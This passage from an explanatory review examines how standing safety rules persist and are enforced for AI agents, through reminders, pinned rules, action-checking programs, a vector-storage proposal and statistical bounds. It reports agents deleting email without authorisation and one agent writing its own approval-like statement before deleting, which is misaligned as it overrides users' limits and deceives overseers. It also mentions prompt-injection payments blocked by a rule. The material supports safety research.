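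A reminder's content seems to matter more than its frequency. In the long coding sessions of *ContextEcho* (2026), repeating the session's original goal word for word affected the assistant's persona, but the effect faded over the next 100 messages. The effect of a single insertion describing the assistant's identity and format lasted over the same span. A reminder about a ban on deletion should therefore contain the ban itself, because a general request to stay on task may not help.

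Software can also insert a reminder when an event makes it relevant. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system with eight event detectors. For example, if an agent gives up after a file-editing error, a short message can remind it to reread the file and try again. This uses fewer tokens than repeating the whole system prompt every few turns. For Yue's rule, the natural event would be a request to delete an email, though the software could simply refuse that request instead.

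### A rule can be present and still fail

Santos-Grueiro's supplementary tests show that keeping an instruction in the context window is far from guaranteeing that a model obeys it. He gave models seven workplace tasks with context budgets of only 96 to 512 tokens and recorded how often they proposed a forbidden action.

| How the software assembled the prompt | Original rules intact | Forbidden proposals, six commercial models | Forbidden proposals, three small open models |
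|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off old text | 28.6% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Rolling summary | 28.6% | 32.1% | 21.4% |
| General reminder to be careful | 28.6% | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Exact rules placed last | 100% | 13.7% | 34.5% |

Copying the rules word for word roughly halved the number of forbidden actions that commercial models proposed, but it did not help the small models. Long context can't explain the remaining failures, because the prompts were very short and the rules came at the end. The small models proposed forbidden actions at a higher rate with the rules present, but this isn't good evidence that the rules do harm. In a paired comparison at the tightest budget, they proposed fewer forbidden actions when they could see the rules, though that difference could also be due to chance.

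Restating the rule in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment also reduced unauthorised deletions without eliminating them. Both results are compatible with Chen's finding of no violations with pinning, because the models and tasks were different, and guaranteeing that an instruction stays in the window doesn't determine how a particular model will respond to it.

### A rule can be absent without causing a violation

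In another test, Santos-Grueiro found no forbidden proposals in 90 runs across five models. In Chen's experiment, agents that had never seen the policy broke it 47% of the time. The two experiments differed in several important ways, so these figures may not conflict.

The rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of the 90 runs. If those 20 runs were independent, finding no violations would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 14%, with 95% confidence. The tool descriptions also hinted at the policy in all 90 runs. And 21 of the outputs were malformed, and an unusable command doesn't show that the agent would act safely.

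The requests also differed. Santos-Grueiro gave neutral instructions that the agent could follow safely, such as to finish a maintenance job. The ordinary helpful response to Chen's requests was the forbidden action, and many of the policies were company rules that a model would have no reason to guess.

Santos-Grueiro's supplementary tests support this explanation. In one task, which involved a document with a secret field, models disclosed the field when the rule against revealing it was missing. They did so in 4 of 24 runs after a neutral request and in 7 of 24 after a request that conflicted with the rule. They never disclosed it when the rule was present. The result of 0 in 90 is therefore weak evidence about Yue's situation, where the agent's task was to clear an inbox and deletion was an obvious next step.

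### Checking the action itself

A deterministic check, one that always gives the same answer for the same input, can enforce a rule even if the model hasn't retained it. A program compares each action the model proposes with stored rules before the action runs, as the mail program described earlier does when it refuses unconfirmed deletions. Shah and Kathrotia propose giving each approval an identifier and counting how often the agent has used it, so that permission to delete one email can't be used to delete a hundred.

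*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested such a check on simulated airline customer service. The agent, a 26-billion-parameter open model, had the airline's policy in its system prompt, but 66.3% of its calls that changed a booking or other record broke the policy. With the check, this fell to 2.6% (3 of 116 calls). In a retail version, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also completed its tasks more consistently, so the check did not succeed merely by blocking everything.

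The check uses only facts from tool results and user messages, not the model's own claims. This would have mattered in the laboratory inbox, where one agent itself wrote a statement that looked like approval and then deleted an email.

Someone still has to translate the written policy into code, and mistakes there can be serious. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to draft the rules, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the ones that authenticate users. After automatically comparing the drafts with the tool descriptions, the system repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail ones. Replaying old sessions exposed another faulty rule from a development test. It would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in successful runs. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that executable rules don't prove that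 a policy is complete, and that a missing exception can still produce a wrong decision.

Even a correct rule can block legitimate work. In a banking test, the rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or already paid. It stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. The agent completed 70.8% of harmless tasks with the rule enforced and 79.2% without it, but with only 16 tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

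### Rules that a program cannot check

A program can enforce a rule reliably only if it can recognise a violation from the proposed action and the recorded facts. Some of the rules that Wang and colleagues tested fit this requirement much better than others:

| Rule | Possible check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Draft messages but never send them | Refuse every call to the send tool | A terminal command that sends email |
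| Never open files in the confidential folder | Compare the file's path with the folder | A copy stored elsewhere |
| Never write the user's phone number in a file | Search the text for the number | The number spelled out in words |
| Cite primary sources instead of secondary ones | No simple check | Most violations |

Yu and colleagues' check covers tool calls but not rules about what an agent may say. A program can search a reply for bullet points or a forbidden word, but it can't reliably decide whether a summary is fair or whether an email is "obviously outdated". A second language model could make those judgements, but it could be wrong.

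Many rules that a program could check still have no check. Shah and Kathrotia cite an analysis of agents' instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software. Those rules, like the ones that require judgement, depend on the model following the text.

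## Storing a safety instruction as a vector outside the model

Software that re-inserts an instruction normally keeps its text. In *Holographic Invariant Storage*, Scrivens (2026) proposes also storing the instruction as a vector of 10,000 numbers. He proves how closely software can recover that vector after mixing it with noise made from the conversation. In the main case, the recovered vector has an expected cosine similarity of about 0.707 to the original, regardless of the conversation's length or content. Scrivens calls this and two related results a "design-time safety contract" because an engineer can calculate them before deploying the system.

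The main proof is short and correct, but the conversation never damages the stored vector. The software adds the noise itself, and the amount it adds determines the figure of 0.707.

### Computing with random vectors

The method belongs to a family called vector symbolic architectures, or hyperdimensional computing, which gives each item, such as a word or an instruction, its own long vector. Scrivens uses "bipolar" vectors with 10,000 entries, each either +1 or −1. A computer can create a new vector by choosing each entry with the equivalent of a coin toss.

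For bipolar vectors, cosine similarity is the share of positions where two vectors agree minus the share where they differ. Two random vectors agree in about half their positions, so their similarity is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01. In *Hyperdimensional Computing*, Kanerva (2009) calculates that fewer than one in a billion random vectors differ from a given vector in less than 47% of positions, which corresponds to a similarity above 0.06. Software can therefore keep drawing new random vectors with little risk that two of them will be similar.

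Kanerva notes that more than a third of a vector's entries can change and the result will still be closer to the original than to any unrelated vector. With a third of the entries flipped, the similarity to the original is 0.33, which is 33 standard deviations above the average for unrelated vectors.

The sum of several vectors resembles each of them but doesn't record which items belong together. If software adds the vectors for "USA", "Mexico", "dollar" and "peso", the result doesn't show which country uses which currency. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, describe the usual solution, called binding. For bipolar vectors, whose entries are all 1 or −1, binding means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The product resembles neither vector, but multiplying it by either one gives back the other,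 because every entry multiplied by itself equals 1.

Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, use binding to store three facts about a country in one vector:

$$r = \text{name} \otimes \text{USA} + \text{currency} \otimes \text{dollar} + \text{capital} \otimes \text{Washington}$$

Multiplying $r$ by the vector for "currency" gives the vector for "dollar" plus two leftover products that don't resemble any vector in use. Some noise is unavoidable because the three facts share one vector. To remove it, the software compares the result with a codebook, a list of every vector that could be the answer, and picks the closest. This works only if the codebook already contains a clean copy of the vector for "dollar".

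### The protocol in eight dimensions

During setup, the software encodes the instruction as a bipolar vector $v$ and draws a random key $k$. It stores the key and the product $h = k \otimes v$ outside the context window. To recover the instruction later, it follows these steps:

1. Encode the current conversation as a vector $n$ and rescale it to the same length as $h$.
2. Add $n$ to $h$ and take the sign of each entry, which is +1, −1, or 0 if the two entries cancelled out.
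3. Multiply the result by $k$.
4. Find the closest vector in a codebook of candidate instructions, and insert that instruction's text into the context window.

Here is an example with eight entries instead of 10,000:

| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key $k$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Instruction $v$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
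| Stored product $h$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise $n$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum $h + n$ | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Signs of the sum | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Signs multiplied by $k$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row matches the instruction in four positions and has zeros in the other four. Its dot product with $v$ is 4, and the two vectors have lengths $\sqrt{4}$ and $\sqrt{8}$, so their cosine similarity is $4/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.707. If the codebook also contains the instruction (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), that instruction's similarity to the last row is 0, so the software picks the right one.

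### Why the similarity is 0.707

The example has exactly four agreements between $h$ and $n$, which is the average for random noise. To prove the general result, let $D$ be the number of dimensions and $A$ the number of positions where $h$ and $n$ agree. Where they agree, the sum is 2 or −2 and its sign matches $h$. Where they differ, the sum is 0. The vector of signs therefore has $A$ nonzero entries, all of them correct, so its dot product with $h$ is $A$ and its length is $\sqrt{A}$. The length of $h$ is $\sqrt{D}$, which gives

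$$\cos = \frac{A}{\sqrt{A}\,\sqrt{D}} = \sqrt{\frac{A}{D}}$$

Multiplying by the key flips the same entries in both vectors, so the similarity between the recovered vector and $v$ is the same. If the noise is random and independent of $h$, each position has an even chance of agreement. As $D$ grows, $A/D$ approaches 1/2 and the expected similarity approaches $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707.

With 10,000 dimensions, there is very little variation around this value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, puts the chance that $A/D$ falls outside 0.45 to 0.55 below $10^{-21}$. Inside that range, the similarity is between 0.67 and 0.74.

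The result depends on leaving cancelled entries at zero. If the software instead replaced each zero with a random +1 or −1, about half of those guesses would be right and half wrong, so they would add nothing to the dot product on average. But the vector's length would increase to $\sqrt{D}$, and the similarity would be

$$\frac{D/2}{\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{D}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Schlegel et al. and Kleyko et al. both describe random tie-breaking as the usual rule for components that sum to zero when software converts a sum back into a bipolar vector. Leaving those components at zero is better, because random values only add noise. The difference hardly matters for finding the right codebook entry, since the similarity is 71 standard deviations above chance with the zeros kept and 50 with random tie-breaking.

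Taking signs suppresses no noise in this case, although Scrivens describes it as the "primary noise-suppression mechanism". Every entry of the sum is 2, −2 or 0, so taking signs only halves the vector. The sum has a similarity of 0.707 to $h$ even before signs are taken. Two random vectors of equal length in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so their sum lies at about 45 degrees to each of them, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707.

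### Noise that follows a bell curve

An encoded conversation need not consist of +1s and −1s, so Scrivens also analyses noise whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Exact cancellation then has zero probability. Suppose an entry of $h$ is +1. Its sign survives if the noise there is above −1, which has probability $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is again the probability that a standard bell-curve draw falls below a given value. By symmetry, the same holds for entries of −1. Subtracting the share of wrong signs from the share of right ones gives an expected similarity of

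$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the noise is about as long as the stored vector, and the similarity after taking signs is 0.683, slightly worse than the plain sum's 0.707. With $\sigma = 2$, the similarity after taking signs falls to 0.38.

### How much depends on the noise

The proof of the 0.707 figure assumes that the noise is independent of the stored vector and that the two have exactly the same length.

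If the noise agrees with $h$ in a fraction $q$ of positions, the formula above gives a similarity of $\sqrt{q}$. This is 0.5 if they agree in a quarter of positions and 0.32 if they agree in a tenth. If the noise were the exact opposite of $h$, every entry would cancel, leaving nothing to recover.

Ordinary text is very unlikely to come close to this. The key is random, so $h$ is also random relative to any text whose author doesn't know the key. An attacker who knew the key and the encoder could look for text that cancels more of the vector. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) proves that a simpler decoding rule, which compares the noisy sum directly with the codebook, can tolerate deliberately chosen noise only up to about half the length of a codebook vector. Scrivens's noise is as long as the vector. The same rule has a much higher bound for random noise,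 which can be roughly nine times as strong as the stored vector with 10,000 dimensions, 1,000 codebook entries and a 1% chance of error.

The 0.707 figure is much more sensitive to the exact length of the noise vector. If the noise is bipolar but slightly too long, with entries of ±1.1, every entry of the sum takes the sign of the noise, and the similarity to the instruction is 0. If the entries are ±0.9 instead, every entry takes the sign of the stored vector $h$, and recovery is perfect.

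| Length of the noise relative to the stored vector | Bipolar noise | Bell-curve noise | Either kind, without taking signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.707 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The same jump would occur at 0.999 and 1.001. In Scrivens's appendix, the similarity decreases steadily from 1 when the noise approaches zero, through 0.707 when the lengths are equal, to 0 when the noise grows without limit. For bipolar noise, those three values are correct, but the similarity takes no values in between. The last column also shows that when the noise is slightly too long, the plain sum still contains plenty of information about the instruction, which taking signs destroys.

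Any two bipolar vectors with the same number of entries have the same length, so equal lengths are easy to arrange. Scrivens describes the rescaling as a design constraint, comparable to the volume control that keeps an audio signal at a fixed level. The similarity does not depend on how long the conversation is because the software rescales the noise every time. But an engineer who can set the noise level has no reason to choose one that gives a similarity of 0.707 when a slightly lower level gives perfect recovery.

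### Several instructions in one vector

For an agent with several standing instructions, Scrivens considers giving each instruction its own key, summing the products, and adding one noise vector. When the software recovers one instruction, the others act as additional noise.

With two instructions, each entry of the wanted vector is combined with two random signs, one from the other instruction and one from the conversation. The recovered sign is wrong only if both random signs differ from the wanted entry, which happens a quarter of the time. Three quarters of the recovered signs are therefore right, and the similarity is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

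For $m$ instructions, Scrivens offers the approximation $\sqrt{1/(m+1)}$ and says that the exact probabilities do not simplify to a single formula. Two formulas are enough, however. Let

$$b = \frac{1}{2^m}\binom{m}{\lfloor m/2 \rfloor}$$

which is the probability that $m$ coin tosses produce exactly $m/2$ heads, rounded down if $m$ is odd. In high dimensions, the similarity is $b$ when $m$ is even and $b/\sqrt{1-b}$ when $m$ is odd. These formulas match Scrivens's simulations almost exactly.

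| Instructions | $\sqrt{1/(m+1)}$ | Measured by Scrivens | Calculated from $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 5 | 0.408 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| 9 | 0.316 | 0.284 | 0.283 |

The approximation overestimates recovery for any number of instructions above one, by 15% for two. A guarantee has to give a minimum level of recovery, so this formula can't serve as one. Scrivens advises engineers to use the measured values for precise planning, but the abstract and conclusion still list the approximation among the contract's guarantees.

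The measured values also apply only when the noise is as long as one instruction's vector. The protocol for a single instruction rescales the noise to the length of the stored vector. If software did the same with three instructions, the noise would be $\sqrt{3}$ times as long, and the similarity would fall from 0.474 to 0.25. The codebook lookup would still work at that level, but an engineer relying on the published table would expect nearly twice the similarity.

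### What the simulations tested

Scrivens ran the protocol 1,000 times with a new random stored vector each time and noise made from adversarial text. The mean similarity was 0.7072, with a standard deviation of 0.0036, close to the 0.7071 and 0.0035 that the proof predicts. Scrivens acknowledges that the simulation only checks that the program implements the mathematics correctly, and that the bound comes from the proof.

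Other runs used web addresses and citations, jailbreak prompts (which try to get a model to break its rules), or passages of literature as noise. All gave about 0.71, because the software converts each text into 10,000 signs unrelated to the key, which have the same effect as random signs. The result therefore doesn't show that the method resists jailbreak prompts in particular.

A more realistic test used a codebook of 20 safety instructions and accumulated noise over 50 simulated turns. The software found the right instruction at every turn. The correct entry had a similarity of about 0.65 to the recovered vector, compared with 0.13 for the runner-up. This is strong evidence that the lookup works, as the theory predicts.

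The similarities fit the theory less well. They averaged 0.633, and the last turn's was 0.648. Scrivens attributes this to noise closer to a bell curve, but the formula for that case gives 0.683, nearly five standard deviations above the final value. The accumulated noise evidently did not have the distribution that the formula assumes. On the first turn, with only one noise vector, the similarity was 1.0 instead of 0.707. Scrivens doesn't explain this, but it would follow from the calculation above if a rounding error left the noise slightly shorter than the stored vector.

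Scrivens also compares the method with a simulated re-insertion of the instruction, which adds one copy of $v$ to the stored product and a growing number of noise vectors. With 20 noise vectors, the similarity to $v$ is about 0.21, whereas Holographic Invariant Storage stays at 0.707. But only Holographic Invariant Storage shrinks the noise to the length of a single vector. If the simulated re-insertion did the same, its similarity would stay at about 0.58. Scrivens warns that the comparison favours the new method by construction. The simulation also differs greatly from real re-insertion, which puts the instruction's exact words into the window.

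### The pilot with language models

Scrivens then tested whether the full system makes models safer. Four open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) each went through a scripted 30-turn conversation in which 14 turns asked for something harmful. Each model ran 30 trials in each of six conditions, for a total of 720. In one condition, the software ran the protocol at every turn and re-inserted the safety instruction when a similarity score fell below 0.25. Other conditions re-inserted it on a timer, at random turns, or when a separate monitor detected a change in the conversation. A program classified the responses by looking for keywords.

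| Re-insertion | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | Qwen, 3B | Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 69% | 88% | 99.5% |
| Every 5 turns | 79% | 74% | 89% | 99.3% |
| Every 4 turns | 82% | 73% | 88% | 99.5% |
| Random turns | 82% | 77% | 88% | 99.3% |
| Embedding monitor | 83% | 72% | 86% | 99.3% |
| Holographic Invariant Storage | 84% | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |

For the smallest model, harmful requests received a safe response about 6 percentage points more often with Holographic Invariant Storage than with no re-insertion. The p-value was 0.013 before correction for five comparisons and 0.065 after, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The method had no significant advantage over the timer that re-inserted the instruction equally often, every 4 turns (p = 0.29). Scrivens estimates that the experiment had only a 15% chance of detecting a difference of the observed size and would need about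 200 trials per condition for an 80% chance.

The results for the other models give no reason to expect an advantage. Llama did best with reminders at random turns, and the 7B model was already so safe that there was almost nothing to improve. All the trials also followed the same script, so they are poor evidence about other conversations.

The results also depend on which model scores the responses. When Scrivens had a different language model reassess 270 of the trials, its labels matched the original ones for 79% of the responses. The new model rated 94% to 99% of Gemma's and Llama's responses as safe, compared with 69% to 84% originally. None of the differences between conditions was significant under the new scoring.

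Even a much larger experiment of this kind would not test whether a similarity of 0.707 is useful, because the language model receives the text of a codebook entry rather than the recovered vector. A timer would insert the same text. As long as the lookup finds the right entry, the two methods can differ only in when the text appears.

### The clean instruction is already in storage

The main objection to the method is that the software doesn't need to recover anything. It stores the key and the product $h$ outside the context window, where the conversation can't change them, and multiplying them gives the instruction's vector exactly. In the eight-dimensional example, multiplying the third row of the table by the first gives the second, with a similarity of 1. Kleyko and colleagues note more generally that recovery is free of noise when software builds a vector using only binding.

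The protocol introduces the noise by encoding the conversation and adding it to $h$, and the remaining steps remove part of that noise. The vector is also unnecessary, because a language model takes text as input and the codebook has contained the instruction's text since setup. With one instruction, the lookup has only one correct result, so the software could have stored that entry's number instead of the vector.

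Scrivens considers a version of this objection, which asks why software shouldn't simply re-insert the text from the lookup table. He replies that this confuses keeping a copy with guaranteeing recovery. He argues that a plain lookup table has no proven bound on recovery from a corrupted representation, no score to show when a reminder is needed, and no way to plan capacity in advance.

The first of these would matter if something outside the protocol corrupted the vector, but nothing does. Vector symbolic architectures are useful when several items have to share one vector or, as Kleyko and colleagues discuss, when the hardware is unreliable. If the hardware did introduce errors here, the key and the codebook would be at risk too. The vectors don't save space either. A key and a product, with 10,000 signs each, together take up 2,500 bytes, whereas one of Chen's 47-token policies is probably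 about 200 characters long.

#### Detecting drift

Nobody has found a good rule for when to remind a model of its instructions, so a score that showed when the model was about to neglect them would be valuable. Scrivens proposes using the similarity between the instruction's vector $v$ and the noisy sum before recovery as this score, and re-inserting the instruction when the score falls below 0.25.

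In the 50-turn test, the score stayed near 0.14, below the threshold at every turn. Binding makes $h$ unrelated to $v$, so the score would be close to 0 even with no conversation. Scrivens describes the low score as the expected behaviour for accumulating noise, but noise isn't the cause. Because the alarm would already be on before the first message, it can't show when an instruction starts to lose influence.

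The score must have behaved differently in the pilot, where it triggered a reminder about every four turns on average. Scrivens describes that score as comparing the encoded conversation with the stored instruction. If so, it needed an encoder and a cosine similarity, but no added noise, signs or recovery. The embedding monitor in the same experiment also compared encoded text, and did about as well.

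The encoder may not be suited to detecting drift. Scrivens encoded 500 varied texts and compared every pair to check that noise would be independent of the stored vector. The similarities looked like those of random vectors, and none was above 0.04. This result supports the proof, but an encoder used to detect drift should give related texts similar vectors, and the test provides no evidence that this one does. Even a good encoder would only measure what the conversation is about. An agent can spend hours on unrelated work without breaking a rule, or break the rule while discussing its subject.

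#### Planning capacity

Scrivens illustrates capacity planning with an engineer who wants ten safety instructions active at once. He says their similarity would be about 0.27, too low for reliable lookup, so the engineer would know in advance that the system needs a codebook.

The exact formula gives 0.246, which is still about 25 standard deviations above chance, so the lookup would be very reliable. In experiments with the same kind of vector, Schlegel and colleagues stored 15 bound pairs in one vector and found that about 780 dimensions were enough to retrieve them from a codebook of 1,000 entries with 99% accuracy. Ten instructions in 10,000 dimensions are therefore far below the limit. The engineer would need a codebook even for a single instruction, because the software has no other way to turn the recovered vector back into text.

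The capacity limit exists only because the method adds the instructions together, whereas ten sentences stored in a file don't interfere with one another. The engineer needs to know how many instructions a model can follow at once, and the formula can't predict that because it includes nothing about the model.

Scrivens concedes that the method does not guarantee obedience, that a re-inserted instruction still competes for attention like any other text, and that it remains open whether the method's properties improve behaviour. He presents the contract as his contribution, rather than a demonstrated practical advantage.

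Scrivens also mentions a design in which software would inject the recovered information into the model's hidden states instead of looking up its text. Recovery errors could then affect the model's behaviour, because no codebook would correct them first. But a language model could not use a vector of 10,000 signs without a learned translation into its hidden states, and Scrivens has not built or tested one.

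## What a guarantee from storage to behaviour must assume

An instruction can fail in four places, so it controls an agent's action only if its text is present in the window and the model finds it, uses it and obeys it. The probability that all of this happens is

$$P(\text{present}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{present}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{used})$$

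where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose software guarantees that the text is present, and each of the other probabilities is 0.95. The product is 0.86, so the chain fails about one time in seven. If one factor has no known lower bound, the guaranteed minimum for the product is zero, however high the others are.

In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the agent deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions even when the rule was restated, so the product of the remaining factors was at most about 0.87. The product may be lower, because an agent can leave email alone without having used the rule.

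The factors also have to describe the same kind of session. A retrieval score can't be used as the probability that a model finds a standing instruction nobody asks about. Neither can the 0.707 in Scrivens's guarantee, because it is a similarity rather than a probability.

### What each guarantee covers

| Source | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Has anyone checked the assumption on real models? |
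|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Different prompts leave different final states | Exact arithmetic and plain gradient descent | No states matched in billions of comparisons, but real models round their numbers |
| Xiang | A prompt's effect on each later state shrinks towards zero | Bounded attention scores, and hidden states above a minimum length | Yes, in three small models and on short texts |
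| Ghaffari and colleagues | Accuracy falls to a base rate as distractors increase | A fixed ceiling on the needed item's score, and independent bell-curve scores for distractors | Partly: the formula fitted the highest scores in one small model but not in another |
| Vasylenko and colleagues | Relevant tokens get all of a head's attention at any length | Every distractor scores lower by a fixed gap | Only indirectly, through retrieval tests on small models |
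| Scrivens | The recovered vector has a similarity of about 0.707 to the original | Noise unrelated to the stored vector and exactly as long | Not with text from live conversations |
| Santos-Grueiro | Every applicable rule is in the prompt, or the software stops | The store is complete, and the software knows which rules apply | In simulated cases with the rules already stored |
| Yu and colleagues | A tool call that breaks a coded rule does not run | The code matches the policy and covers every route | In simulated customer service, where 2.6% of the airline agent's changes still broke the policy |
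| Bound from testing | The failure rate is below a limit, with stated confidence | Tests are independent draws from the conditions of use | The test results alone can't show this |

The results of Xiang and of Ghaffari and colleagues guarantee eventual failure, so they can't supply a lower bound for the chain. Yu and colleagues' check doesn't depend on the chain, because it acts on the tool call itself. For rules that a program can't check, testing provides the only bound on the model's behaviour.

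### Deriving a result and establishing its axioms

If a proof is valid, any doubt about its conclusion comes from its assumptions. *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (Odriozola Schick, 2026) takes as axioms that every model has a finite context window and that response quality degrades as the window fills. Its theorem is that a system meant to preserve understanding across many sessions should maximise the information it carries per token.

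The paper also gives a formula for fidelity after $P$ tokens, where $D$ is the share lost per 100,000 tokens:

$$F(P) = 1 - \frac{D\,P}{100{,}000}$$

Setting this equal to a target fidelity gives the point by which the system should have compressed its context:

$$P_{\text{gate}} = \frac{100{,}000\,(1 - F_{\text{target}})}{D}$$

With $D$ at 2% and a target of 97.5%, the gate is at 125,000 tokens. Odriozola Schick recommends compressing at about half that, because the model has to write the summary inside the same window. The algebra is correct, and if the formula holds, a larger window does not move the gate.

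Only measurement can show whether the formula holds. The estimate of 1–2% for $D$ comes from more than 60 sessions on the author's own system, and lowering it from 2% to 1% doubles the gate to 250,000 tokens. The paper describes the straight line as an approximation and predicts that quality will stay nearly level and then collapse, but the curve's actual shape is "not yet measured". If quality does collapse this way, the formula would put the gate in the wrong place even with a precise value of $D$.

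The axiom that the window is finite is uncontroversial for current models, but the other axiom assumes much of what researchers disagree about. With $D$ at 2%, the formula gives a fidelity that falls from 95% at 256,000 tokens to 90% at 512,000, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on retrieval in that range. The paper may not mean retrieval accuracy by fidelity, but nobody can test the axiom without an agreed way to measure fidelity.

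There is also a gap between the axioms and the theorem, because a memory can have a higher ratio of information to tokens and still hold less information. For example, a memory with 20 units of information in 100 tokens has a higher ratio than one with 100 units in 1,000 tokens, but it has lost 80 units. The paper separately requires compression to preserve information, and keeping a standing instruction depends on that requirement. A compressor instructed only to "maximize signal" and "minimize tokens" could drop a one-line rule about deletion.

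The main evidence has the same weakness. After 62 sessions, the author's compressed memory took up about 6,000 tokens, compared with a projected 16,000 without compression. These figures confirm that the memory stayed small but don't measure what it preserved.

### Many turns, many chances to fail

A low failure rate for one action can still mean a high one for a session. If an agent breaks a rule with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent turns, the chance of at least one violation is

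$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each turn has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 turns is 63%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for harmful responses. A model that is safe 95% of the time at each turn has a guaranteed chance of only 60% of staying safe for 10 turns, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50.

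Multiplying in this way gives a valid guarantee only if the 95% holds in every safe state the conversation could reach, not just on average over tested conversations. In Gamage's debugging session, for example, Mistral Large 3's early rate of breaking the bullet-point ban would badly understate the risk later in the session.

The union bound avoids any assumption about how turns are related:

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

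Here $p_t$ is the failure rate at turn $t$ across all sessions. Adding the rates counts a session twice if it fails twice, so the sum can be too high but never too low. At 0.1% per turn, the bound reaches 100% after 1,000 turns and is useless. For the bound to guarantee a risk below 1% over a 1,000-turn session, the rate per turn has to be below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

If the agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule at each turn, the share of 1,000-turn sessions with a violation can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, depending on how violations at different turns are related. The share is 0.1% if compaction drops the rule at the start of one session in a thousand and the agent then breaks it at every turn. It is 100% if no session has more than one violation, because the rate averages one violation per session.

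When harm requires several unlikely steps, a shared cause can make it more likely than it would be if the steps were independent. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with two steps that both succeed exactly when the same hidden condition holds. If that condition has a probability of 1%, the agent completes both steps 1% of the time. If the steps were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, it would complete both 0.01% of the time.

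A conversation can violate a rule even when each turn looks acceptable on its own. For example, six payments of $20 break a $100 limit on total spending. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe in this way and proposes catching them by scoring the whole conversation.

### What clean tests can show

Testers can estimate the failure rate directly instead of deriving it. If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound $u$ on the failure rate solves $(1-u)^n = 0.05$, which gives

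$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which would give an upper limit of 3.6%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests if none fail, and about 474,000 if one does.

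Aviation sets a much stricter limit of one failure per billion hours for functions such as flight control. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites this limit and proposes that regulators set numerical limits for AI too. Showing through testing alone that a system meets the aviation limit would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. The paper's method needs far fewer samples because it fits a bell curve to a model's confidence scores and calculates the failure probability from the curve, though Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a bell curve.

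For long sessions, it is better to test whole sessions than separate turns. About 300 clean sessions of 1,000 turns each would show that the risk per session is below 1%. This takes as many turns as showing that the risk per turn is below 1 in 100,000, but it only requires the sessions to be independent of each other, and turns within a session can depend on each other in any way.

Testing stages separately takes less effort, but the result then depends on how the stages combine. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a test in which Gemini 1.0 models failed ten times at each of four milestones in a dangerous task. From these 40 failures, they calculated how many attempts an agent could make with at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

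Both figures rely on the "transport assumption" that the success rate from each prepared starting point is at least as high as the rate in deployment, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this. Anyone who measures retention, retrieval and compliance in separate experiments and multiplies the results needs a similar assumption.

#### Choosing what to sample

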